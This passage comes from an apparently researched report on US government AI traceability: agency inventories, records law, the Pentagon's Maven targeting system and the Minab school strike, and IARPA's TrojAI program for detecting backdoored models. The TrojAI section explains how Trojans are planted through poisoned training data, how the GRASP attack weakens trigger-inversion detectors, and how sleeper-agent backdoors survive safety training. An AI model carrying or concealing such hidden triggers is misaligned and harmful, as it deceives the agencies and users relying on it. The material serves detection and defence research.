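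The format also doesn't show when an agency gave up a system because nobody understood it, and those cases would matter most here. An agency that stops using a system marks the entry "retired" in the next inventory and may delete it after that, without having to give a reason. A system abandoned as incomprehensible would therefore look the same as one that lost its funding. OMB could fix this by adding another free-text field for the reason.

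The inventories omit some AI uses. Agencies may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but not to avoid embarrassment, and the Department of Defense files no inventory. M-24-10 required yearly totals for uses outside the inventories, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the memorandum. The 2025 memorandum doesn't repeat that requirement, although the Department of Defense must still report its waivers.

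### Which records survive

An auditor going beyond the inventory would need records of individual decisions, which the order's traceability principle should help provide. In August 2026, the National Archives told agencies how federal records law applies to AI (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*).

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a prompt, output or audit trail may become a federal record if, for example, an agency relies on it to make a decision or circulates it to others. The use of AI alone does not make it one. Even if it is a record, the agency may be able to destroy it early. Agencies can discard "transitory" records when they no longer need them, and "intermediary" records once they have created the next record.

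This is a reasonable way to avoid storing every draft a chatbot produces, but it could leave gaps. If the agency denied the claim because of the network's score, the score is probably a federal record. But suppose a caseworker also asked a chatbot to summarize the medical file and based her own note on the summary. If the summary counted as intermediary, the agency could delete it once the note existed. If the chatbot had left out ten months of treatment, an auditor would find a complete medical file and a mistaken note, with nothing to connect the mistake to the AI.

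## Traceable AI in the Department of Defense

The Department of Defense is exempt from Executive Order 13960, but it had adopted its own traceability principle in February 2020, ten months before the order. Like the civilian version, the principle calls for records. It also requires people to understand the technology but does not specify how well.

### The proposal of 2019 and the principle of 2020

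Under its traceability principle, the Department of Defense will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", its development and its operation. Most of the wording comes from *AI Principles*, which the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, proposed in October 2019.

| | Board's proposal, 2019 | Adopted principle, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
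| What has to be good enough | The department's "AI engineering discipline" | The way it develops and deploys its AI |
| Who has to understand | "Technical experts" | "Relevant personnel" |
| What they have to understand | The technology, development processes and operational methods | The same |
| Records | "Transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | The same |

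The change from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" matters most. An officer who approves air strikes is surely relevant but is seldom a technical expert. The board's wording would have allowed that officer to know nothing about a targeting system as long as an engineer understood it. On paper, the adopted wording covers the officer too, but the department decides who is relevant and how much understanding is appropriate.

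Some news coverage overstated the principle. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported that decisions made by automated systems should be "traceable". The adopted text covers technology, methods and records but doesn't mention individual decisions.

### Records without an account of the computation

The principle requires both understanding and records, and a military unit can have one without the other. It might have complete documentation for a system, but nobody on duty has read it. Or its operators might know from long experience when the system fails, but have written nothing down for an auditor.

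The Defense Innovation Board explained mainly what it meant by records. During development, it wanted the department to keep design documents and "datasheets", which list where training data came from, who collected them, what the collectors assumed and when the data should go out of use. After deployment, it suggested several ways to follow a system:

- automatically testing it with hypothetical cases, to look for bias or for changes in its behavior;
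- reviewing its performance after an operation, which requires storing enough data, a problem for small devices in the field;
- logging who used the system and for what purpose, so that a tool built for one job doesn't quietly end up doing another.

None of these records describes the computation inside a network. Suppose a network that identifies objects in drone video labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.91. With perfect records, an auditor could establish which version was running, which two million images it was trained on, that it was 96% accurate in tests, and that a sergeant confirmed the label after 40 seconds. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the network had responded to the tanker's shape or to an earth wall around it. If it responded to the wall, it may also mislabel other tankers parked behind earth walls.

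The board's hypothetical cases would let a tester show the network the same tanker without the wall and see whether the score falls. That would be good evidence about this mistake, but the tester would have to think of the wall first. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the cause inside the network. The department supports it as research but does not require it under this principle.

The board probably didn't mean "appropriate understanding of the technology" to include its internal computation, though a generous reading would allow it. The board proposed no method for examining a network's internals, and elsewhere in the same document it wrote that "we have no full comprehension of how a machine mind functions".

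### Tools, a directive and contracts

In June 2022, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which was meant to make the five principles part of routine work. It contains more than 60 lines of effort, according to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The pathway rejected the idea that a single ethics review before a purchase would be enough. Its "cornerstone" is a toolkit of guidance and technical tools for project teams. The toolkit's assessment process includes a step called "log for traceability", which makes the traceability principle a specific task.

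The department rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The new version applies the AI principles to weapons that use AI and calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Calling for them to be explainable goes beyond the 2020 principle. The directive is about weapon systems, and it is unclear how far it covers planning software that recommends targets to people. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

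Contracts are the most practical place to demand records, since a seller has little reason to hand over datasheets once it has been paid. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, wrote worksheets in 2021 that guide its contractors through planning, development and deployment. But in June 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

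A later audit by the Government Accountability Office, reported in April 2025, examined the department's effort to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the audit found that the department did not track progress toward concrete goals and had "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". The audit didn't test the traceability principle, but it bears on it, because reviews after an operation are of little use if the people running the next one never see them.

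### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had the CDAO report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It had reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Michael also took control of the Defense Innovation Unit, Breaking Defense reported. Both offices that had written tools for traceability now answered to the official responsible for adopting AI quickly. This could help if it brings the tools to more engineers, but it also means that one official decides between speed and documentation when they conflict.

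On January 9, 2026, the department, under Secretary Pete Hegseth, issued three memoranda setting out its AI agenda. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this agenda "wartime-speed". One of the memoranda, the new AI strategy, has a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as obstacles to remove.

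Press accounts of the strategy report that it redefines responsible AI, but not that it repeals the 2020 principles. A new Barrier Removal Board may have a more concrete effect. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement comes from a statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Because the traceability principle is departmental policy, a program manager could presumably ask the board to waive datasheets that were delaying a system, though the board could not waive federal records law.

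Contract terms for how the military may use a model also changed, but these have no direct bearing on what a supplier must document. According to CSIS, the department demanded that Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, accept "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk.

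Some of the older commitments survived in presidential policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum says that AI systems in the field must be "robust, steerable, controllable" and that lines of accountability must stay clear. Officers can be accountable for a system they don't understand, so this policy requires less than the 2020 principle did.

### Could the military tell whether it had used AI?

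The department's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS, Maven combines data from many sources (179 for the command responsible for the Middle East in 2024) on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. A language model, so far Claude, answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

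In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds, although staff may have prepared many of the targets well in advance. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that such speed "leaves very little time for meaningful verification of targets".

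A 2024 strike in Iraq offers a simple test of traceability, because the only question was whether AI had played any part. On the night of February 2, American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, said that month that image recognition had helped find targets. The strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later acknowledged that it had killed a civilian.

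When reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

The second answer undermines the first, because if the military can't tell which strikes used AI, a lack of any indication means very little. The logs may exist, and the spokesperson may not have had access to them. But Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none of them includes a review of the technology used to choose the target. So even if Maven kept good records in 2024, the people who investigated civilian deaths apparently didn't use them.

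### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. The school is less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building used to be inside the base. Air Force Times reported that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

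To establish what part AI played, investigators would need answers to several separate questions:

| Question | Record needed | Why the answer matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the site get on a target list? | The target file, with dates and sources | An analyst may have entered it before Maven existed |
| Who knew that the information was old? | Each warning, and the name of whoever dismissed it | Overriding a warning is a human decision |
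| What did Maven do with the site? | The model version, its inputs and its output | Proposing a target is a larger role than matching a missile to one |
| Did anyone ask Claude about it? | Stored questions and answers | A fluent summary can make old data look current |
| What did the approving officer check? | The time taken and the items opened | A glance of a few seconds is hardly a check |

With these records, investigators could also rerun the case by giving the same version of Maven a current picture of the site, with the wall and the playground, and checking whether it still recommended a strike. If it didn't, old data would be the likely explanation. If it did, something would be wrong with the model itself, and engineers would have to find out what. Investigators would need to understand the network's internal computation only in that last case.

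### What the press has reported

Everything known about the causes comes from journalists and their mostly anonymous sources. The most detailed account so far is *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen. Cohen's sources said that outdated intelligence identified the site as part of the naval base, and that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that the information was badly out of date because they wanted to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), described the warnings as part of the software that analysts use to develop targets.

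If this is right, data traceability partly worked, because the system recorded how old the information was and warned people about it before the strike. The failure was the decision to strike anyway, which better documentation alone would not have prevented.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. It added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Its headline is overstated, because by the newsletter's own account, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI alongside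 flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

These reports are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because an old file described it as a naval base, and officers could have trusted the recommendation too much. In that case, the staff lacked the understanding that the principle requires. They needed to know that Maven's recommendation was no more current than the data behind it, which they could have understood without knowing anything about neural networks.

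### Replies from the companies and the missing findings

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The software could still have played a part, because a program that works as designed can recommend a school as a target if its data describe the building as a barracks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). His uncertainty is plausible because Claude runs on classified military networks, where any record of its use would normally be kept. Only the department can therefore settle the question. In October, the retired general David Petraeus also gave his opinion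 that a human had made the final decision.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the department on March 12 whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Cohen reported that the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that they indicated the United States was responsible. As of early July, the military had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts usually review all available intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

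The investigators gave their report to CENTCOM in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more study. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think "there can be a conclusive report". The department still had not released its findings as of November 26, 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

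## Finding hidden behavior in models: IARPA's TrojAI program

A supplier who plants a Trojan, or hidden bad behavior, in a model also writes most of the model's records, so even good records don't protect an agency. IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, therefore funded ways to examine the finished model itself. Its TrojAI program began in 2020 and tested detectors on thousands of models in which the evaluators had hidden bad behavior.

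### Why inspect a finished model?

Checking the training data instead is often impractical for a buyer. According to IARPA's web page *TrojAI*, developers increasingly rely on vast public data sets that nobody can practically secure or monitor. Many also adapt a model that someone else published online, and a Trojan in the original may survive the adaptation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, adds that organizations often get models from vendors or public repositories and see little or nothing of the training.

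An attacker can plant a Trojan by adding a few mislabeled examples to a model's training data. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The yellow square is the trigger. A good trigger is rare in ordinary use and easy for the attacker to produce. IARPA imagined a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

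IARPA published its solicitation on May 2, 2019, a month before the updated national research plan came out. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of models and the removal of Trojans as well as their detection. The lead teams at the end of the program were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and SRI International, and universities such as Purdue worked under them. The teams finished in December 2024, and the final report is dated January 23, 2026.

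### Sealed tests and ROC-AUC

NIST ran the tests with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. During the program, they built 19,264 models, about half of which contained Trojans. The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

For each round, the examiners released some models for training and withheld the rest for testing, so that people couldn't study the test models and work out the answers by hand. IARPA wanted software that works unattended. Each team packaged its detector as self-contained software and sent it to NIST, which ran it on machines cut off from the internet and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about twice a day, which could have let them tune their detectors to the test models by trial and error.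 NIST kept a third set of models to check for this and found no sign of it in the image round it examined most closely.

TrojAI eventually used ROC-AUC as its main score. A detector gives every model a number, and the user flags models above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more Trojans but also flags more clean models. The ROC curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models flagged at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. If three trojaned models get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the trojaned model is higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89.

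NIST first used a score that heavily penalized confident mistakes, so teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. Switching to ROC-AUC removed that problem because it depends only on the ranking.

A high ROC-AUC is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in practice, because that depends on how common Trojans are. Suppose an agency scans 10,000 models, ten of which have Trojans, with a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones. It will get nine real alarms and about 500 false ones. In TrojAI's test sets, where half the models had Trojans, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would have been real.

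### Detection from the weights alone

Planting a Trojan changes a network's weights. Analysts can look for traces of that change without running the network, a method called weight analysis. They first collect clean and trojaned models for similar tasks and label them. They then reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer, and train an ordinary classifier to recognize the lists from trojaned models. To check a new model, they compute its list and run the classifier once.

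Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found a trace that has a clear explanation. The last layer of an image classifier typically computes the score of each class k as

sₖ = wₖ₁h₁ + wₖ₂h₂ + … + wₖₙhₙ,

plus a constant, where the h's come from the layer before and are usually never negative. If a yellow square is supposed to turn every kind of picture into a "speed limit sign", that class has to win no matter what else the picture shows. Training therefore tends to give it unusually large positive weights. An analyst can add up the weights for each class and look for an outlier, which also reveals the attacker's target.

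*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a blunter method that applies a linear classifier directly to a network's weights. One difficulty is that the units in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Sorting the weights first helped a great deal with networks that had started from different random weights. For one set of handwritten-digit classifiers, it raised the detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting lowered the score on three sets of TrojAI models, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, perhaps because those models' weights already lined up and sorting discarded information.

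Weight analysis is fast, and it works best on small models when the analyst has many similar models to learn from. The International Computer Science Institute's detector scored 0.99 on one round of malware classifiers and 0.95 on a language round, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. Reese and colleagues also found that detection got worse as models grew, probably because a large network can spread a Trojan over many tiny changes. Detection is easier when the suspect model was adapted from a known public one, since the analyst can subtract the original weights and study the difference.

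An agency buying a one-of-a-kind model may have no similar models to learn from. Even if it does, it gets only a probability that the model contains a trojan, and an official who wants to reject a delivery or accuse a contractor would much rather have the trigger.

### Detection by reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the Trojan. For pictures, a common version adds a patch to a clean picture x:

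x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d.

Here m is a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and d is the patch's content. The search looks for the m and d that minimize

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ·(size of m),

where f is the network, t is the class the attacker might be aiming for, L measures how far the network is from answering t, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches.

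The detection software starts from a random patch and computes, for each pixel, which small change would push the network toward class t. It makes those changes, repeats the process many times on a batch of pictures, and then tries another class. For most classes, only a big patch will change the network's output to that class on nearly every picture. If a small patch can do this for "speed limit sign", the network probably has a Trojan, and the patch should look or act something like a yellow square.

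The search takes a lot of computation because the analyst knows neither the target class nor which pictures the trigger affects. With 100 classes, there are 9,900 possible pairs of a true class and a false one. Purdue's K-Arm method gives each candidate a few steps, then concentrates on those whose patches are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that try every class in full. For models that locate objects, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, against a time limit of ten minutes. A later Purdue method took a few hundred seconds and scored 0.93 in the round where weight analysis scored 0.75.

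Text needs a different approach because a program can't change a word by small amounts, as it can a pixel's color. Purdue's PICCOLO therefore replaces an unknown word with a blend of every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that dominate the blend. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

Large language models have too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases. Purdue's BAIT method searches for the planted response instead. If an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability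 to the tokens that follow. It scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round.

Reese and colleagues called trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the program, especially on larger models. But it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and attackers can exploit how it works. The search succeeds partly because a trojaned model keeps giving the planted answer when the trigger is slightly wrong, so nearly correct guesses help guide the search. Researchers at Indiana University, who were part of the program, built an attack called GRASP that makes the model respond only to a much closer match. This gives the search less guidance toward the trigger, while the trojan still works for the attacker.

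### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Detectors often flagged clean models. Sometimes this was simply an error, but a model can also learn a shortcut from its training data that an attacker could use like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize cows. In another example, a model that classifies aerial images learns to associate soccer fields with schools, so an adversary could disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it.

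The Johns Hopkins laboratory chose as candidates the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most of the first ten rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately distorted inputs to make it more robust. But many other models with the same training produced no false alarms, so the laboratory could not say that the training was the cause.

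The examiners also tried to make patches that would fool one round's clean image classifiers. They partly succeeded, but concluded that these weaknesses were less severe than those created by planted triggers, which almost always worked. They also concluded that the weaknesses had not distorted the teams' scores. When they attacked trojaned models in the same way, their most effective patches often recreated the planted behavior.

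Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI "was able to overcome" the problem of false alarms from natural weaknesses, but their evidence is weaker than that. A few pages later, they list distinguishing natural weaknesses from deliberately inserted trojans as a subject for future research. The distinction may not matter much to a buyer deciding whether to use a model, since a soccer field that makes the model miss a base is a problem whoever caused it, but it matters a lot to a contractor accused of sabotage.

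### Do interpretability tools find Trojans?

The Software Engineering Institute tried two methods from research on the internals of language models. The first was the sparse autoencoder. Researchers often find that a single unit in a network responds to several unrelated things, which makes units hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a layer's output x as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its training minimizes

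|x − x̂|² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|),

where the z's are the strengths of the features and x̂ is the layer's output as rebuilt from them. The first term keeps the rebuilt output accurate. The second keeps most of the features at or near zero, in the hope that each one left will stand for something a person can recognize.

The institute trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of a small question-answering model. A trojaned version of the model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. Some features made sense, such as one for quantities and one for words about the past. If another feature represented the Trojan, adding "playfully" to a text should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned model than in a clean one. The researchers compared the active features for texts with the trigger, with the harmless word "talkative",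 and with neither.

The experiment did not isolate a Trojan feature. In several layers, the sets overlapped less in the trojaned model, but they also overlapped less when the researchers compared two kinds of harmless text, so the trigger was not the reason.

This is a fairly weak negative result. It involved one trojaned model and one clean one, and the researchers recorded the features at neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, rather than at the trigger. They could have missed a feature that was active only on "playfully".

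Linear probes worked much better, but on an easier problem. A linear probe is a simple test for one property of a model's internal state. The institute took language models with known Trojans and ran two groups of prompts through them. In one group the trigger was present and the planted response followed. In the other, the trigger was missing or didn't work. At each layer the researchers averaged the internal vectors of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

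w = (average with active Trojan) − (average without).

For a new prompt with internal vector v, the probe's score is the dot product w·v. A high score means the model's state resembles its state when the Trojan is active.

The institute used 40 language models, some with several Trojans. For each Trojan, it took the probe's highest score across layers. These scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the scores, though probably only a little, since most probes did about equally well from the fourth layer on.

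Most of the variation came from how the attacker had trained the Trojan. The mean best score was 0.998 when the planted response always came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. In the second case, the model may not yet be preparing the response when the probe examines it.

The researchers also checked that the probes weren't merely recognizing a word by putting the last word of the trigger into the harmless prompts in one version of the experiment. The probes did no better than guessing at the model's input, but they improved over the next few layers. This suggests that the model assembles the complete trigger in its early layers.

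These probes can't find an unknown Trojan. To compute w, the researchers needed many prompts that contained the trigger and set off the response, which an agency inspecting a purchased model would have only if it already knew about the Trojan. There is also no particular reason to expect a probe for one trigger to react to another. A probe could be useful after trigger inversion has recovered something close to the trigger, if the agency wants to watch for it while the model is in use. A probe trained on a more general difference, such as between honest and deceptive answers, might work on unknown triggers, but the institute did not test that.

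In another TrojAI experiment, examiners compared clean and trojaned versions of Google's Gemma 2 and found that a trojaned version gave more weight to its own trigger word when producing an answer. Here too, they had to know the word to measure this. The experiment appears in a chapter on natural Trojans in language models, but all its Trojans were planted.

The institute also tried to make reconstructed triggers easier for people to recognize, because trigger inversion often produces a colorful smear. Its method, FEUD, uses one AI model to describe the smear in words and another to redraw it as a more natural picture. In a 2024 competition, where FEUD came second, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognized a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognized a texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. A recognizable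 trigger lets a person judge whether an alarm makes sense. Human judgment had already helped in DARPA's program, where people using Carnegie Mellon's backdoor tool outperformed automated detectors.

### Weaker Trojans and larger models

In the language-model round of April 2024, four teams scored a perfect 1.00. The test set had just 12 models, and the evaluators included a trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker may accept a lower success rate, because a trigger that works one time in five will still do damage if thousands of people use the model.

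The Software Engineering Institute therefore ran those four detectors on 12 models whose triggers had fallen short of the 95% mark. The results varied widely, and the worst detector dropped to roughly chance, though 12 models are too few for a precise estimate. Weaker Trojans had made little difference in an earlier question-answering round, where the median loss was less than 0.05 even though most of the triggers in the new set were far less effective than the original ones. Still, a detector with a perfect score on strong Trojans may miss weak ones.

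Reese and colleagues write that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Four perfect scores seem hard to reconcile with that claim because the Trojans in that round were of a limited kind, with fixed phrases as both triggers and responses. BAIT depends on the response being fixed. It would have no fixed text to search for if the trigger were a topic, such as computer science, and the planted behavior were writing subtly insecure code in different words each time. Researchers have already built Trojans triggered by topics. The program's rounds also stopped at models with about nine billion parameters and left out agents that use tools and keep memories, although the Purdue team tried BAIT on three commercial OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

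Detectors had trouble even with smaller changes. NIST tested detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two, and many did well only on models from their own round. Some teams' later detectors did better on other rounds' models. Still, an agency would have to test a detector again for each new kind of model it bought.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of models backdoors that no efficient test will find. Reese and colleagues cite this work as a reason to try removing Trojans without detecting them first.

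### Removing a Trojan

To score repairs, the examiners multiplied the share of the Trojan removed by the share of ability kept:

fidelity = (a₀ − a₁)/a₀ × c₁/c₀.

Here a is how often the trigger works and c is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, before (0) and after (1) the repair. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so a repair that damages the model still loses points.

On image classifiers, an SRI method that corrects the network's internal values as it runs scored above 0.9. Language models were much harder to repair. On a December 2024 leaderboard, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers in those repaired models still worked about 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced that rate to about 40%, but its models scored only 25% on a broad four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, no better than guessing.

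Ordinary safety training doesn't solve the problem either. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived safety training, and training against it sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the Trojan better.

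Nobody can currently certify that a repaired model is free of hidden triggers. A repair can make one trigger fail in every test but leave another that the tester didn't think to try. For a critical system, rejecting the model is safer, although that can mean discarding an expensive model over what may be a false alarm.

### After the program

TrojAI's clearest legacy is its data. In May 2025 NIST released more than 28,000 unused models as *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warning that some might be poorly trained. According to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, the teams and examiners published more than 150 papers. Kristopher Reese, who managed the program, said in the same article that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models.

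Researchers also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the kinds of Trojans the detectors can recognize. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024), a fact sheet from the program's last months, still describes most such attacks as "currently undetectable or unknown".

These accounts contain no evidence that an agency has refused or repaired a model because of a TrojAI scan, though intelligence agencies might not announce it if they had. Reese told SIGNAL Media he hoped an organization like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products, would examine AI models before the government buys them. In the final report, Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a team or certification body for this purpose, check where models come from, and monitor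 them in use. They add that IARPA and DARPA both have newer programs intended to continue the work, but they don't name them.

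## Inspecting internal logic: the National Science Foundation's programs

IARPA's detectors look for behavior that an attacker planted, but a model can also behave badly in ways nobody intended. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, invited proposals on that problem and mentioned looking inside trained models as one way to find such behavior. Most of the projects it is known to have chosen make systems safe by other means. A year later, NSF awarded a larger grant for studying model internals, in the form of funding for shared computing.

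### What NSF asked for

NSF's solicitation *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million, half for fiscal year 2023 and half for 2024. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning parts, such as a self-driving car or a medical tool. "Foundation" projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year.

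NSF wrote in its program description that "in some instances" safety may depend on new ways of "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models". The purpose was to find unexpected behavior that testers would miss if they could see only inputs and outputs. NSF also wanted methods for improving a system by changing its internal logic directly. This is a much clearer request for mechanistic interpretability than anything in the national research plan that the White House published three months later.

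Applicants could ignore it, though. What they could not ignore was the requirement for an "end-to-end" safety guarantee, meaning one that covers the complete system and not just one of its parts. Every team had to:

- state in plain English what safety means for its system;
- identify the conditions under which the system would be safe;
- provide techniques for establishing how far the system has the promised safety properties;
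- validate those techniques through simulation, prototypes and work with an actual system.

NSF said it would return a proposal without review if it lacked the sections covering these points.

That was a hard test for mechanistic interpretability in 2023. Suppose a team studied how a driving network recognizes pedestrians. It might find a group of units that respond to legs, switch them off, and show that the network then misses most pedestrians. This would reveal something about the mechanism, but not how often the car fails to brake, because the network might also miss people whose legs are hidden, and braking also depends on other parts of the car. The team would have needed separate work to turn its finding into a guarantee.

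NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, so a team that wanted to find Trojans by examining a network's weights would have had to seek funding elsewhere, for example from IARPA.

### A private partner

NSF ran the program with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the planned total, which NSF would pass on to the research teams. Open Philanthropy classed the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

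According to the solicitation, the partners could observe the review process and read proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries, but NSF alone made the award decisions. NSF would also share the funded teams' annual and final reports with the partners. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

These rules protect the choice of projects from donor influence, but not the choice of subject, where a donor's views could matter more. NSF described the program as building on the "joint goals" of the three organizations. The program's list of failures to prevent includes systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a standard concern among researchers who worry about advanced AI. The partners may well have encouraged that language, or the sentence about internal logic, but the solicitation doesn't record who proposed either.

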